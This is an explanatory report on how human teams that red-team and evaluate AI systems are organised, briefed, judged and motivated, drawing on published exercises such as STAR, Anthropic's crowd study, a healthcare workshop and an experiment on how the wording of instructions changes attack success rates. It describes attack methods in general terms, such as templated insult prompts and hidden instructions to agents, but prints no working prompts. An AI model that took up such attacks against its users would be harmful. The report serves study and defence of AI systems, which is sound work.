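# How human teams that red-team and evaluate AI systems are organised and motivated

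## What is a human red team, and what forms does it take?

A human red team is a group of people who attack an artificial intelligence (AI) system to learn what harm it can do. They may coax a chatbot into explaining how to commit a crime, or slip hidden instructions to a software agent, and they record what worked so that somebody can fix the system or hold back its release. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have all adopted red teams, according to *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024). Members range from permanent employees and contracted experts to volunteers, crowdworkers and ordinary users.

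Red-teaming is a form of safety evaluation in which testers act as adversaries and try to make an AI system fail. Safety evaluation includes any structured test of whether a system can or will do something harmful, even one without an adversary, such as a fixed list of questions that a program scores. A tester is anyone who probes a system or judges its outputs, salaried or not.

Official definitions have not been much tighter. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called AI red-teaming "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that this definition did not specify who besides the developer should take part, what resources they should get or how they should report. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper, Barocas and colleagues, 2026) notes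 that automated approaches also blur the line between red-teaming and benchmarking, which means scoring models on a standard test. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a proposal for public red-teaming, places red-teaming within the wider field of testing, evaluation, validation and verification, but acknowledges that the practice still lacks a coherent theoretical foundation.

An auditor checks a system or a company against a stated standard and should have no stake in the result, whereas a red team is supposed to improve the organisation it attacks. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners and participants and observed three public events. They write that a red-teamer needs independence of mind and enough understanding of the organisation to be useful to it. Wood and Duggan, cited by Feffer and colleagues, warned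 that people who mistake a red team for an audit may share less about their weaknesses.

Red-teaming is much older than AI. Singh and colleagues trace it to the devil's advocates of the Roman Catholic Church, to wargaming, and to the "tiger teams" that assessed the reliability of aerospace vehicles. The US military was using the name by the 1960s, when a red team represented the Soviet Union and a blue team represented the United States. Computer security professionals adopted the idea and brought in hackers. By the early 2010s, Google and Facebook were paying outsiders bounties, which are payments made only for valid findings. In a penetration test, experts look for exploitable holes in a system. Security professionals still distinguish this from red-teaming, which also examines the people and procedures around the system. By that standard, much AI red-teaming is narrow. In *Red Teaming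 AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) complain that it looks for flaws in individual models and overlooks how models, users and their surroundings interact.

### The forms in use

Singh and colleagues summarise research on outside evaluation in which independence depends on who selects and pays the evaluators, who controls the scope of their work, how much access they get and what happens to the results. These questions are also a good way to tell all the forms of red team apart. The table gives the usual arrangement for each form, though real exercises often mix them.

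| Form | Who selects the testers | Who pays | Who directs the work | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | The developer | The developer, by salary | The developer's managers | The developer |
| Contracted experts | The developer, or a testing firm it hires | The developer, directly or through the firm | The developer sets the scope; the experts choose much of the method | The developer |
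| Crowdworkers | The organiser, from people who sign up to a platform | The organiser, by the task or the hour | The organiser, through written instructions | The organiser |
| Prize contest | Entrants select themselves | Sponsors, who pay for successful entries | The organisers, through rules and target behaviours | Organisers and sponsors, sometimes the public later |
| Volunteer event | Attendees select themselves, or hosts invite them | Usually nobody | The hosts | The hosts and participating developers, sometimes the public |
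| Outside evaluator | The evaluating organisation | The evaluator, from grants, public money or the developer's fee | The evaluator, within the access it has | The evaluator and usually the developer, sometimes a government or the public |
| Embedded evaluator | The outside organisation, with the developer's consent | Depends on the agreement | The outside organisation, within agreed limits | Both organisations, on agreed terms |

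The developer appears in nearly every cell of the first two rows. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018 as a group of specialists from several disciplines, and its remit grew beyond security holes to include failures such as offensive or false content. Permanent staff are still expensive to deploy. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that her team red-teams only major model releases, because doing it for every minor change would cost too much and slow down experiments.

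Contracted experts may report to the developer or to an intermediary firm, and this seems to affect how they see the job. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, testers at outsourcing firms described red-teaming as a simulated attack aimed at technical risks, while employees of technology companies described a more interpretive job of assessing both the system's responses and the human side. These accounts show that people use "red-teaming" for more than one kind of work, but they come from a few people describing their own jobs, so they are weak evidence of how common each kind is.

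Hand-picked experts also tend to get better conditions than crowds. Across six publicly reported exercises, Feffer and colleagues found that experts had fewer limits on time and computing power, and sometimes received a version of the model without its safety guardrails. Crowds had limited time and could reach the model only through an interface that the developer controlled. In the best-known crowd exercise, from 2022, Anthropic let crowdworkers decide what counted as harmful and later published the 38,961 attacks they produced.

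Contests and volunteer events overlap. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, three groups from outside the AI developers (AI Village, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI) invited the public to look for 21 kinds of weakness in models from eight developers. The hosts scored the event like a capture-the-flag game, in which players earn points for solving set challenges, and it produced an open dataset. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) classifies the 2024 edition as offering money. It also describes a contest associated with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, in which at least a thousand entrants competed for prizes by making AI agents misbehave.

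An outside evaluator is an organisation other than the developer that tests a system or reviews the developer's safety practices. For example, in the AI Democracy Projects, the news outlet Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study asked five leading models questions about elections. State and local election officials and experts in AI and elections assessed the answers for bias, accuracy, completeness and harmfulness, and Proof News published an account of the testing. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator whose staff work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. This arrangement lets them see more, and it makes the terms of their agreement with the developer very important.

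### Finding, judging and reporting

Every form of red-teaming involves three jobs: finding an output that looks like a failure, judging whether it is one and how bad it is, and reporting it to someone who can act on it. Each job can fail separately, so even a skilful attack is wasted if a tired reviewer marks the output as harmless or the report never leaves the team.

Organisers divide these jobs in different ways. In a 2021 Meta exercise, each crowdworker tried to provoke a chatbot into offensive language, then marked whether each reply would be acceptable in a friendly conversation with a new acquaintance. In the British contest, the entrants attacked and the organisers reviewed the results. In a third exercise, run with the security company Gray Swan, professionals did all three jobs, filing vulnerability reports and working with the system's administrators on the repair. Most published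 work concerns the first job, attacking. Among the human exercises that Feffer and colleagues classify by role in their 2026 review, testers wrote prompts in 17 and evaluated in 4.

Judging is hard because people disagree about harm. A 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues separates risks whose definition and danger people agree on, such as a leak of private data, from risks on which they may not agree, such as unfairness. Once a tester has found a leak, there is little to debate, but a verdict of unfairness depends on who the judges are and, if they discuss it first, on who speaks up.

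Reporting has the fewest rules. The 2024 survey found no standard procedure for disclosing results, and organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour from only three of the six exercises it covered. Sometimes they had a reasonable motive for withholding them, since details about national security risks can themselves be dangerous. But without examples, outsiders can't tell whether the red team found little or the organisers left out what it found.

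### Interacting teams and pooled individuals

In most of the forms above, testers can work as an interacting team or as pooled individuals. Members of an interacting team work together and see or discuss one another's findings. Pooled individuals, whom psychologists call a nominal group, work alone, and somebody combines their findings afterwards. One healthcare exercise in the 2026 review split its participants into 12 groups of three to five people, while Anthropic's crowdworkers each had their own conversations with the model.

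A group called a "team" may be an interacting team or a set of individuals whose results are pooled. One interviewee in *Organization Matters* described a team of four in which each member monitored a different set of keywords. They would be an interacting team if they compared notes every afternoon, but pooled individuals if they only sent their results to the same manager.

The distinction matters because two common problems in group work have different causes. Dominance is influence on a group's conclusions out of proportion to a member's knowledge. It requires interaction, since a confident colleague cannot talk a tester out of a finding if the two never communicate. Social loafing means putting less effort into a shared task than one would alone, and the closely related problem of free-riding means holding back because other people's work will secure the shared reward. Shared responsibility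 or credit is enough to cause either, even when members have no contact.

Separating the members of a red team doesn't stop them from loafing, and giving each person individual credit doesn't stop one of them from dominating the discussion, so an organiser worried about both problems has to address each one. Suppose a hundred strangers test a model from home and split a bonus equally if together they find enough failures. Nobody can dominate, but everyone has a reason to leave the work to the others. If three reviewers instead discuss an output before each signs their own verdict, each has a reason to work, but the most senior may still settle the matter in the first minute.

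An exercise can also organise people differently for different jobs. Crowdworkers may attack alone while a small committee judges what they found, in which case one person can easily dominate the judging, though not the attacks. Psychologists developed these ideas by studying other kinds of group task, so how strongly they apply to people who attack AI systems needs separate evidence.

### What the published exercises look like

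The 2026 review by Feffer and colleagues gives a partial picture of how common each arrangement is. It covers 228 works on AI red-teaming, 38 about exercises carried out by people and 190 about automated methods. The review focuses on a simulation of how the wording of instructions changes the results, but an appendix sorts the human exercises by design, and its lists add up as follows.

| Feature | Exercises in each class | Unclassified, out of 38 |
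|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | 14 individual, 5 team | 19 |
| Incentive | 12 money, 2 other | 24 |
| Duration | 2 under an hour, 4 hours to days, 3 weeks | 29 |
| Number of testers | 15 under 100, 3 from 100 to 999, 1 of 1,000 or more | 19 |
| Timing | 11 each in their own time, 8 all at once | 19 |

The shortest exercise with a stated length gave testers 30 minutes, and the longest gave them two weeks. Individual work outnumbers teamwork by nearly three to one, and money is the usual incentive where the review records one. But its lists leave half of the 38 exercises unclassified by collaboration and about three quarters unclassified by duration, and they name only about thirty of the exercises at all.

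The review's classifications are also somewhat uncertain. It puts HackAPrompt, a contest whose organisers describe it as global in scale, among the exercises with fewer than 100 testers, which looks like a mistake. It also counts the Gray Swan exercise as individual red-teaming, although the professionals in it were competing with an AI agent to attack computer systems, not testing a model. Three of the researchers coded overlapping parts of the material and discussed their disagreements but did not measure them, so there is no figure for the coding's reliability. These problems do not overturn a ratio of 14 to 5, but they make the exact numbers uncertain.

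A bigger problem is that the review could draw only on public reports, and Zhang and colleagues observe that non-disclosure agreements often hide red-teaming from view. In-house teams, whose members presumably talk to each other every day, are the most likely to be missing. The predominance of individual work may therefore reflect who publishes more than how most testers work.

Published team and individual exercises tend to differ in schedule as well as teamwork. Four of the five team exercises had everyone working at the same time, and the timing of the fifth is unclassified. Of the seven individual exercises with a known schedule, five let testers work in their own time. Any comparison of results between the two groups would therefore also reflect the difference in schedules. The evidence on pay for teams is even more limited, with only two exercises to draw on. HackAPrompt offered money,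 and an event at the 2024 CAMLIS security conference offered something else.

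## How are testers chosen, briefed and given their share of the work?

A red team's organisers must choose the testers, decide which version of the system they will attack, write their instructions and tell them what to hand in. Each choice limits what the testers can find. A tester without medical training will probably miss a plausible but dangerous prescription, and a tester who gets only the finished product can't learn what the model would do without its safeguards.

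### How OpenAI sets up an outside red team

OpenAI has used outside testers for major releases since its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, a white paper by OpenAI staff (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), divides the process into four steps: choosing the group, choosing the version of the model, supplying instructions and an interface, and turning the results into tests the company can repeat.

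OpenAI's staff make the first decision about what to test, because they have seen the early results and know where the model is likely to outperform its predecessors. For each area, they try to state who might harm whom, and how. For the language model GPT-4, they prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, they worried more about misleading pictures and biased portrayals of people. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), the campaign for its o1 models covered resistance to attack, the planning of real-world violence, the natural sciences and AI research.

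The company then looks for people who know these areas. It has recruited some through OpenAI's *Red Teaming Network*, an open call to experts in many fields. Outsiders can add to the list of areas once they start work. But OpenAI uses the initial list to decide whom to invite, so the team may have no expert who would notice a risk that nobody inside the company thought of. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that many testers have research or business interests, and that an early look at a model can give them an unfair advantage over their competitors.

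The second decision is about access. OpenAI describes four kinds, and a campaign can use more than one.

| Version that testers attack | What they can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased, without safeguards | What the model can do early in its development | The model is awkward to use and may not show its full ability |
| Unreleased, with some safeguards | Whether the model refuses what it should refuse | Its safety differs from that of the finished product |
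| Unreleased, with safeguards on the model and the system around it | Whether the surrounding protections work too | The enforcement that catches abusive users may be missing |
| Released product | How the whole product stands up to attack | The public already has it |

The instructions depend on what OpenAI wants to know. When it is looking for new risks, it often gives testers an open-ended brief. In more structured campaigns, it assigns areas to test, describes an imagined attacker and sets a format for reporting results. The interface also affects how testers work. Programmers can run large batches of attacks through an API, while an ordinary chat window encourages testers to behave more like customers. A third option is a platform that shows several answers side by side and has testers answer set questions about them.

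Testers usually report the exact exchange, the type of harm, and a severity rating with their reasons for it. OpenAI staff then decide whether an existing policy covers the example and, if none does, whether to write one or change how the model should behave. Testers of GPT-4o, for instance, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice. This was both an impersonation risk and a product defect, and OpenAI used the recordings to build tests for it. For DALL-E 3, staff had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers' successful ones. A standard report makes such reuse easy, but a form with fixed categories may discourage testers from recording anything that fits none of them.

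In the white paper, OpenAI describes its own practice and illustrates it with its successes. Ahmad and colleagues do not compare campaigns that differed in only one of these choices, so their account is good evidence of what OpenAI does but only weakly supports the claim that its approach works better than the alternatives.

### What different testers find and miss

In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined in 2024, crowds tended to concentrate on harms that were easy to produce. Some crowdworkers with limited time kept trying to produce the same kind of harm because their attempts succeeded, and risks that needed a more elaborate attack may have gone untested. Experts chose different risks and explored them in more detail, but their better working conditions may explain part of the difference.

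Majumdar and colleagues argue for mixing professions. In their view, technical staff are best suited to look for weaknesses in a model, policy experts can spot conflicts with regulation, ethicists can find clashes of values, and specialists in a field can judge what an error would do in practice. This sounds right, but they did not test it. They also cite research finding that most company employees who red-team have little grounding in languages, culture, history, law or ethics.

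*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, provides better evidence on crowds and the public. It compared dialogues from Anthropic's crowdworkers, the 2023 DEF CON event and its own exercise with conversations that ordinary users of a chatbot had flagged as unsatisfactory. The researchers converted each dialogue into a numerical representation of its meaning and sorted the results into 20 clusters, which reviewers then named. The percentages below, which come from the published counts, show how differently the groups spent their effort across six of the clusters.

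| Theme of the cluster | Anthropic crowdworkers | DEF CON public | STAR testers | Users' complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | under 1% |
| Gender and race bias | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Financial data and celebrities' details | 3% | 13% | under 1% | 1% |
| Passwords and account security | under 1% | 12% | under 1% | 3% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | under 1% | 1% | 30% |
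| Software and image analysis | under 1% | under 1% | none | 13% |

The crowdworkers focused on crime, and the DEF CON players focused on secrets such as passwords. Weidinger and colleagues note that the organisers of the two exercises had not made these areas their main targets, although the set challenges at DEF CON could explain the interest in passwords. Hardly any testers in any group examined ordinary advice, which was the subject of almost a third of the complaints.

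That gap is partly reasonable. People flag answers for being useless as well as dangerous, and a red team hired to prevent bomb-making needn't spend a third of its time on bad recommendations. The exercises also used different models, and the testers couldn't upload files as real users can. Still, an organiser who lets testers choose their targets shouldn't expect their choices to match the problems users meet.

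It is hard to tell from either the survey or the cluster comparison how security professionals compare with other testers. Neither study gave security experts, domain experts, crowdworkers and the public the same model, brief and amount of time, so any ranking of the four groups would be a guess.

### Assigning targets to individuals

STAR aimed to stop testers from drifting towards the easy harms. In January 2024, 225 people produced 8,360 dialogues with an undisclosed chatbot. Each worked individually from a separate set of instructions, which a program had randomly assembled from up to five parts. One part named the rule that the tester should make the chatbot break, such as a ban on hate speech. Others set how aggressive to be and what sort of user to imitate. Testers also had to choose a topic of their own before they began. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, a fifth part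 named a target group by race, gender or both, such as Black women.

Dialogues averaged about 16 turns. After each one, the tester marked whether the chatbot had broken the rule, and two other people rated the dialogue on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If those two ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read the dialogue and both explanations and added another rating. Weidinger and colleagues kept all three ratings, so the third did not override the first two. Medical professionals rated medical dialogues, fact-checkers rated those about public affairs, and members of the target group normally rated attacks on that group.

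Random assignment spread the attacks fairly evenly over the groups, though fewer covered non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men because the organisers could not recruit enough people from those groups. It also let the organisers analyse race and gender in combination, which predicted the chatbot's failures better than the two added separately. Exploratory tests suggested that the chatbot stereotyped some groups of non-white women more often. If testers had chosen freely, they might never have produced enough dialogues about each group to show these patterns.

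The evidence for better overall coverage is weaker. It comes from inspecting a map of the clusters and from comparisons with older exercises that used other models. The team did not run an open-ended version of STAR alongside the structured one. Still, the map suggests that detailed instructions need not make a search narrower than open-ended ones. Separate assignments could also discourage loafing, since someone would be responsible for every gap, but the study did not measure effort.

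#### Does it matter who attacks and who judges?

The organisers tested matching on the attackers as well as on the judges. Members of the target group made about half of the attacks on it, and outsiders made the rest. The organisers had expected members to attack more realistically because they would know the relevant slurs and stereotypes better. Members got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of dialogues and outsiders in 29%, a difference that could easily be chance. Members' attacks may still have been more realistic, because these figures show only how often attacks worked.

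Matching did affect judging. Members of the target group rated the rule as definitely or probably broken in 45% of dialogues about hate speech and stereotypes. For outsiders, the paper gives 30% in the text, 39% in a table and 38% in an appendix. The 30% looks like an error, because outsiders' rates for the two rules taken separately were both around 41%. The real gap is probably about six percentage points. The gap was clear only for hate speech, where members flagged 50% of dialogues and outsiders 41%. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be chance.

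The written reasons help explain the gap. Members more often objected to indirect references and to flattering stereotypes. Outsiders were more likely to let a dialogue pass because the chatbot had added a disclaimer. But they were also more likely to blame it for not contradicting something offensive the user had said, so their standard was different and not simply looser.

The study shows that the choice of judge changes the result, but it can't show whether a higher rate means better judgement, because there is no independent record of which dialogues really were hateful. Weidinger and colleagues argue partly from legitimacy, saying that the people a remark is about should have priority in deciding whether it demeans them. A manager who accepts this argument has good reason to match judges to groups, at least for hate speech.

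The value of arbitration is similarly uncertain. Agreement among the raters was moderate, at 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers judged from the arbitrators' explanations that they had mostly weighed both sides carefully, but did not check whether the arbitrated verdicts were more accurate or more consistent. The explanations also showed that some raters disagreed only because they had read the rules differently, for example on whether a short story that contains a stereotype "promotes" it. An organiser can fix that by rewriting the rule, but would not learn of the problem from a majority vote.

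### Putting clinicians into mixed groups

*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes an August 2024 workshop whose organisers invited people attending a machine-learning conference to look for dangerous medical answers from language models. Of the 46 who came, 18 had a clinical background. The organisers divided them into 12 interacting teams of three to five, each with at least one clinician alongside people from computing.

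Each group chose what to test, because the organisers did not assign harms. After a warm-up for people who had never used a chatbot, each group asked one of its clinicians to describe a normal working process, then looked for steps where a language model might help. Group members wrote realistic questions, put them to one or more of four models, and reported any answer that could hurt a patient. When they found one, they tried small changes of wording to see whether the problem went away. Testers were supposed to act as well-meaning doctors, not attackers, so this was red-teaming only in a loose sense.

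In about two hours the groups reported 32 prompts that drew a harmful answer, fewer than three per group. Made-up facts and misread images were the most common faults, with six cases each. One tester uploaded the same X-ray of a curved spine twice, labelled as before and after surgery, and GPT-4o described a significant improvement, though anyone could see that the images were identical. Another prompt cast GPT-4o as a joint replacement surgeon and described an elderly patient with knee pain. GPT-4o suggested a total knee replacement. It takes a clinician to recognise that this answer was dangerous, because the symptoms pointed to sciatica or another problem that the operation wouldn't help.

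Two to four months later, the organisers ran the prompts again. In their summary, 27 of 37 attempts reproduced a fault on the model where a group had reported it. Faults also appeared on other models, though less often on GPT-4o, which showed only 4 of 14 problems reported elsewhere. A list of harmful prompts therefore goes out of date quickly, and the organisers put more weight on the categories of failure than on the individual prompts.

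The exercise shows that mixed groups can find serious medical errors in an afternoon. Nobody worked alone for comparison, so it's unclear whether groups find more than clinicians working alone would. The participants did not record harmless answers, so a failure rate can't be calculated from the 32 cases. They also preferred ChatGPT, which partly explains why they reported 18 prompts for it and only 9 for Gemini.

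The arrangement also depended heavily on a few clinicians. There were 18 across 12 groups, with at least one in each, so at least six groups had only one. In those groups, the clinician supplied the medical scenario and was the only member qualified to judge the answer. Colleagues from computing could hardly correct a mistake, and the specialist's habits would determine what the whole group looked at. STAR avoided relying on one judge by having at least two people judge each dialogue separately, but its testers could not ask a doctor what a realistic question would be.

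Balazadeh and colleagues planned their healthcare workshop using a list of questions that Feffer and colleagues published in 2024. The questions include why organisers chose some people and excluded others, what blind spots the team may have, why members contribute, and whether their time and tools resemble those of a real adversary. Balazadeh and colleagues wrote that they expected some medical specialties to be missing and assumed that volunteers came out of interest and a wish to improve care. Recording the gaps does not fill them, but it lets readers tell which parts of medicine the workshop covered.

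### Recruiting beyond the usual experts

Some researchers now treat experience of a harm, or of caring for people in trouble, as expertise. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom employers and others often regard as less able. Their advertisements on two online forums warned of offensive content and drew 117 interested people. The researchers then asked about experiences of the stereotype and screened for signs of trauma, turning away seven people and giving them information about counselling.

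These testers drew on discrimination they had experienced to design their attacks. The work was stressful, and some came away thinking worse of their own group, though they also gained a sense of agency. All 20 were targets of the stereotype, so the study doesn't show whether outsiders would have found less, and STAR's result for attackers is a reason not to assume they would have.

Eleven faith leaders from the Seattle area spent a day testing GPT-5 at a workshop at Microsoft Research. In *Red teaming with faith leaders*, Lutz and Weyl (2026) explain that companies have begun to bring in mental health professionals because some users turn to chatbots in a crisis, but that many people in distress go to clergy instead. Four of the leaders were Jewish, three Muslim and four Christian, and eight were men. All had used ChatGPT or something similar and knew of congregants who had used such tools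 for religious or personal matters.

The participants first planned scenarios together, then each practised writing prompts alone, and then they formed three teams with all the faiths represented. Each team took one scenario at a time. Its members tried different prompts, then discussed and recorded the results together. This gave everyone something to do and still let an imam and a rabbi question each other's reading of an answer.

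The faith leaders disputed part of the organisers' brief, which divided users into harmless and malicious, a distinction borrowed from security practice. They thought this too crude and also considered how sincere a user was. They were concerned with harm to families and congregations too, whereas standard tests focus on the individual. Lutz and Weyl illustrate the difference with infidelity, which a psychologist may describe without judging, while a faith leader will see a moral wrong and try to reconcile the person with their partner, community and faith.

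To make these concerns usable by engineers, the researchers expanded the workshop's prompts into a set of 671 and ran them on GPT-4o, an older model. They scored the replies with Microsoft's standard measures for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and with four new measures based on the workshop. The faith leaders' concerns did not fit neatly into the standard categories. That is a good reason to recruit them, because a company that tests only for its existing categories will miss problems outside them.

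The study is small and exploratory. One researcher did most of the sorting of themes, and no group of psychologists or security staff tested the same model for comparison. The briefing may also have led testers to look harder for bias than they otherwise would have. Before testing began, the organisers gave a lecture that presented language models as biased by their makers and as "stochastic parrots", a critical name for programs that string together probable words.

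### How much the wording of a brief matters

Feffer and colleagues tested the effect of instructions directly in 2026, using AI models as the attackers. They started with five sets of instructions written for people: Anthropic's, Meta's, Gray Swan's, those from the UK AI Security Institute's contest and those from the South Korean study. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to a person's autonomy, body or mind) at three levels of specificity, producing 45 sets. For physical harm, the least specific version named only that category, the middle one named loss of life, and the most specific also named instructions for making the poison ricin.

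A single model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each set, and a standard procedure called PAIR refined them step by step. The researchers ran these attacks against five models, making 22,500 attempts, of which 20,812 gave a valid result. Another AI model rated every reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that get a system to produce the forbidden behaviour.

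| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity of the harm | Low 0.183, medium 0.161, high 0.173 | Experimental |
| Examples | With 0.217, without 0.144 | Observational |
| Definitions of harm | With 0.151, without 0.187 | Observational |
| Length | Short 0.180, medium 0.149, long 0.192 | Observational |

The effect of more specific instructions depended on the type of harm. For autonomy, success fell from 0.192 to 0.189 and then 0.153 as the instructions became more specific. For physical harm, it fell from 0.146 to 0.131 and then 0.125. Only psychological harm recovered, falling from 0.207 to 0.160 and then rising to 0.227. It produced the whole rebound in the average, so the average's dip at the middle level of specificity is misleading as a general rule. The effect also varied by target model. On GLM-5.2, which is heavily guarded,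 success with physical harm dropped from 0.139 to about 0.05 once the instructions named anything narrower than the general category.

The other three results, on examples, definitions and length, are observational because the researchers did not vary these features experimentally. Examples and definitions came with the five original texts, and the researchers classified length after the rewriting. Anthropic's instructions differ from Meta's in many ways, so an apparent effect of examples might come from something else in the texts that contain them. Despite the huge number of attacks, there are effectively only five texts to compare for examples and definitions. The ranking by length is also unstable. Long instructions had the highest raw rate, but short ones ranked highest once the statistical model adjusted for differences between targets, harms and templates.

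Together the four features explained about 6% of the variation in success in that model. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target by about 1.31. These changes would raise a success rate of 17% to roughly 20% and 21% respectively. The kind of harm therefore made nearly as much difference as the target, which is a good reason to distrust a safety report that gives a success rate without the instructions behind it. The main patterns were the same when the researchers used a leading commercial model as the attacker or as a target.

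### What a manager of human testers can take from this

No people took part in the experiment, and Feffer and colleagues say that it cannot replace research with people. An AI attacker works from the text alone. It doesn't ask the organiser what a rule means, get bored with a topic, feel sick after an hour of abuse or hear what worked for a colleague. The wording may matter less to people because they can fill in what is missing, or more because they can misread it in ways that a program would not. A manager can't use the difference between 0.217 and 0.144 to predict how adding examples would affect a human team.

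The researchers suggest that definitions lower success because they may set off a model's safety refusals, which would not happen with a human tester. Definitions also help human teams judge attacks consistently. STAR's raters disagreed about fiction because the rules did not say how to treat it. If an organiser cut the definitions to raise the success rate, testers might produce more attacks, but raters might agree less about which of them had worked.

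The researchers think examples give the attacker a pattern to copy. Copying may well raise a human tester's success rate too, but repeating a familiar trick counts as much towards that rate as finding a new one. Examples therefore seem sensible for checking known weaknesses, but they might worsen the crowd's habit of repeating easy attacks when the aim is to discover unknown ones. None of the exercises described here tested this on human red teams.

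The experiment does support some simple precautions. A manager who wants to compare two teams, or two versions of a model, should keep the instructions the same and store them with the results. If testers find few problems in an area, someone should check what testers were told about it before concluding that the system is safe there. Giving testers both assigned targets and free time also makes sense, since assignment covers neglected areas and free exploration may turn up harms that nobody thought to assign. Weidinger and colleagues similarly allow that specialists may find fixed instructions a hindrance and could treat them as starting points.

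A simple experiment could test how examples in a brief affect human testers' results. An organiser with 60 testers could randomly assign half to a brief with examples and half to the same brief without them, with the same model and hours for everyone. Judges who don't know which brief each tester received would then count both the successful attacks and the distinct harms found.

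## Why do some members do most of the work, and what evens out the effort?

Testers who receive the same brief can still do very different amounts of work. In the clearest case from AI testing, Anthropic's crowd exercise, about 50 of roughly 300 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the attacks, according to *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). The data don't show that the other 250 were loafing.

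### A few crowdworkers and most of the attacks

Anthropic recruited 307 of its 324 workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and the other 17 through Upwork, a freelancing site. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations with a model, and could then take another set or stop. Upwork freelancers earned $20 an hour.

Based on the published totals, the 50 busiest workers averaged roughly 620 attacks each, and everyone else averaged fewer than 30. Mechanical Turk workers could finish at least two sets, or ten attacks, an hour, so 620 attacks would take at most about 62 hours, or around two hours a week over the eight months of the exercise. Workers outside the busiest group would have averaged less than three hours in total. A few people coming back every week and many trying the job once or twice would be enough to produce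 the skew.

Skill, spare time, pay and loafing could all have contributed, but the data help with only some of them.

| Possible cause | What Anthropic's data show | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Some workers drew more harmful answers than others, although the organisers assigned models at random | Comparing each worker's effectiveness with the number of sets they chose to do |
| Spare time | Nothing, since the released data do not include hours or reasons for stopping | Time logs and a short exit survey |
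| Pay | Mechanical Turk workers earned more by working faster, and some repeated easy attacks | Offering randomly chosen workers different pay |
| Loafing | Nothing, since nobody worked for a shared reward | Giving randomly chosen workers either individual or shared credit |

Ganguli and colleagues used an automated judge that gave harmful replies low scores, and estimated each worker's skill from the lowest score they obtained in a conversation. Some workers were clearly better than others. But the charts of effectiveness and volume are separate, so they don't show whether the best testers were also the busiest. Other researchers could check, because Anthropic released the scores with an anonymous number for each worker. Anthropic's researchers checked that neither the prolific workers nor the unusually good and bad ones had distorted the main comparison between models.

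The effect of pay is easier to see in what people wrote. Some workers settled on a template, such as asking for an insulting word that starts with a given letter and describes a given group, then changed the letter and the group each time. Ganguli and colleagues point out that paying by the set encourages this, because a worker can earn more per hour without thinking about whether the attack is useful. A worker with 600 attacks may have put less thought into each one than a worker with ten, so the number of attacks is a poor measure of effort. It isn't clear how much of the total came from templates.

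Loafing is the least likely of the four explanations here, because it depends on a shared task, and these workers made their attacks alone and were paid only for their own work. Someone who did one set and left wasn't shirking, because further sets were optional.

No published study appears to have measured social loafing or free-riding inside an AI red team. The evidence on both comes from other kinds of work, such as pulling ropes, inspecting products and checking medicines.

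### Why people hold back in a group

In the 1880s, the French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann had people pull on a rope, alone and in groups. *The science of social loafing*, a post on a management blog (Minnaar, 2026), reports that a group of eight pulled only about half as hard as expected from eight people pulling alone. The group members may each have tried less hard, or they may have tried just as hard but pulled at slightly different moments.

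The same ambiguity can arise in a red team. If four testers working together report half as many distinct failures per head as a tester working alone, they may have put in less effort, or they may have found the same failures as one another. Urging them to work harder would not help with duplication.

Psychologists separated the effects of weaker motivation and poor coordination by having people work alone while believing that others were working with them. Ingham and colleagues (1974) did this with blindfolded people pulling a rope, and Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) did much the same with clapping and shouting. People still tried less hard, although they had nobody to coordinate with. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), a study from the Technical University of Berlin, accordingly attributes the loss in group performance to both.

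In a 1993 meta-analysis of many loafing experiments, Karau and Williams proposed the collective effort model to explain the results. It holds that people work hard on a shared task to the extent that they expect their own effort to produce a result they value. *Lean back or lean in?* summarises their findings that people loaf more when nobody can evaluate their individual contribution, when the task seems to have little value, when they expect a colleague to do well, and when their contribution duplicates someone else's.

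A third reviewer may read a chatbot transcript that two capable, trusted colleagues have already passed. The reading duplicates their work, and if the team issues a single verdict, nobody will know who read carefully. If the reviewer also suspects that the developer will release the model whatever the team finds, all four conditions are present.

Harder tasks reduce loafing, because people feel the group needs them. People attacking a well-guarded model might therefore loaf less than people judging hundreds of dull replies, but nobody seems to have compared the two.

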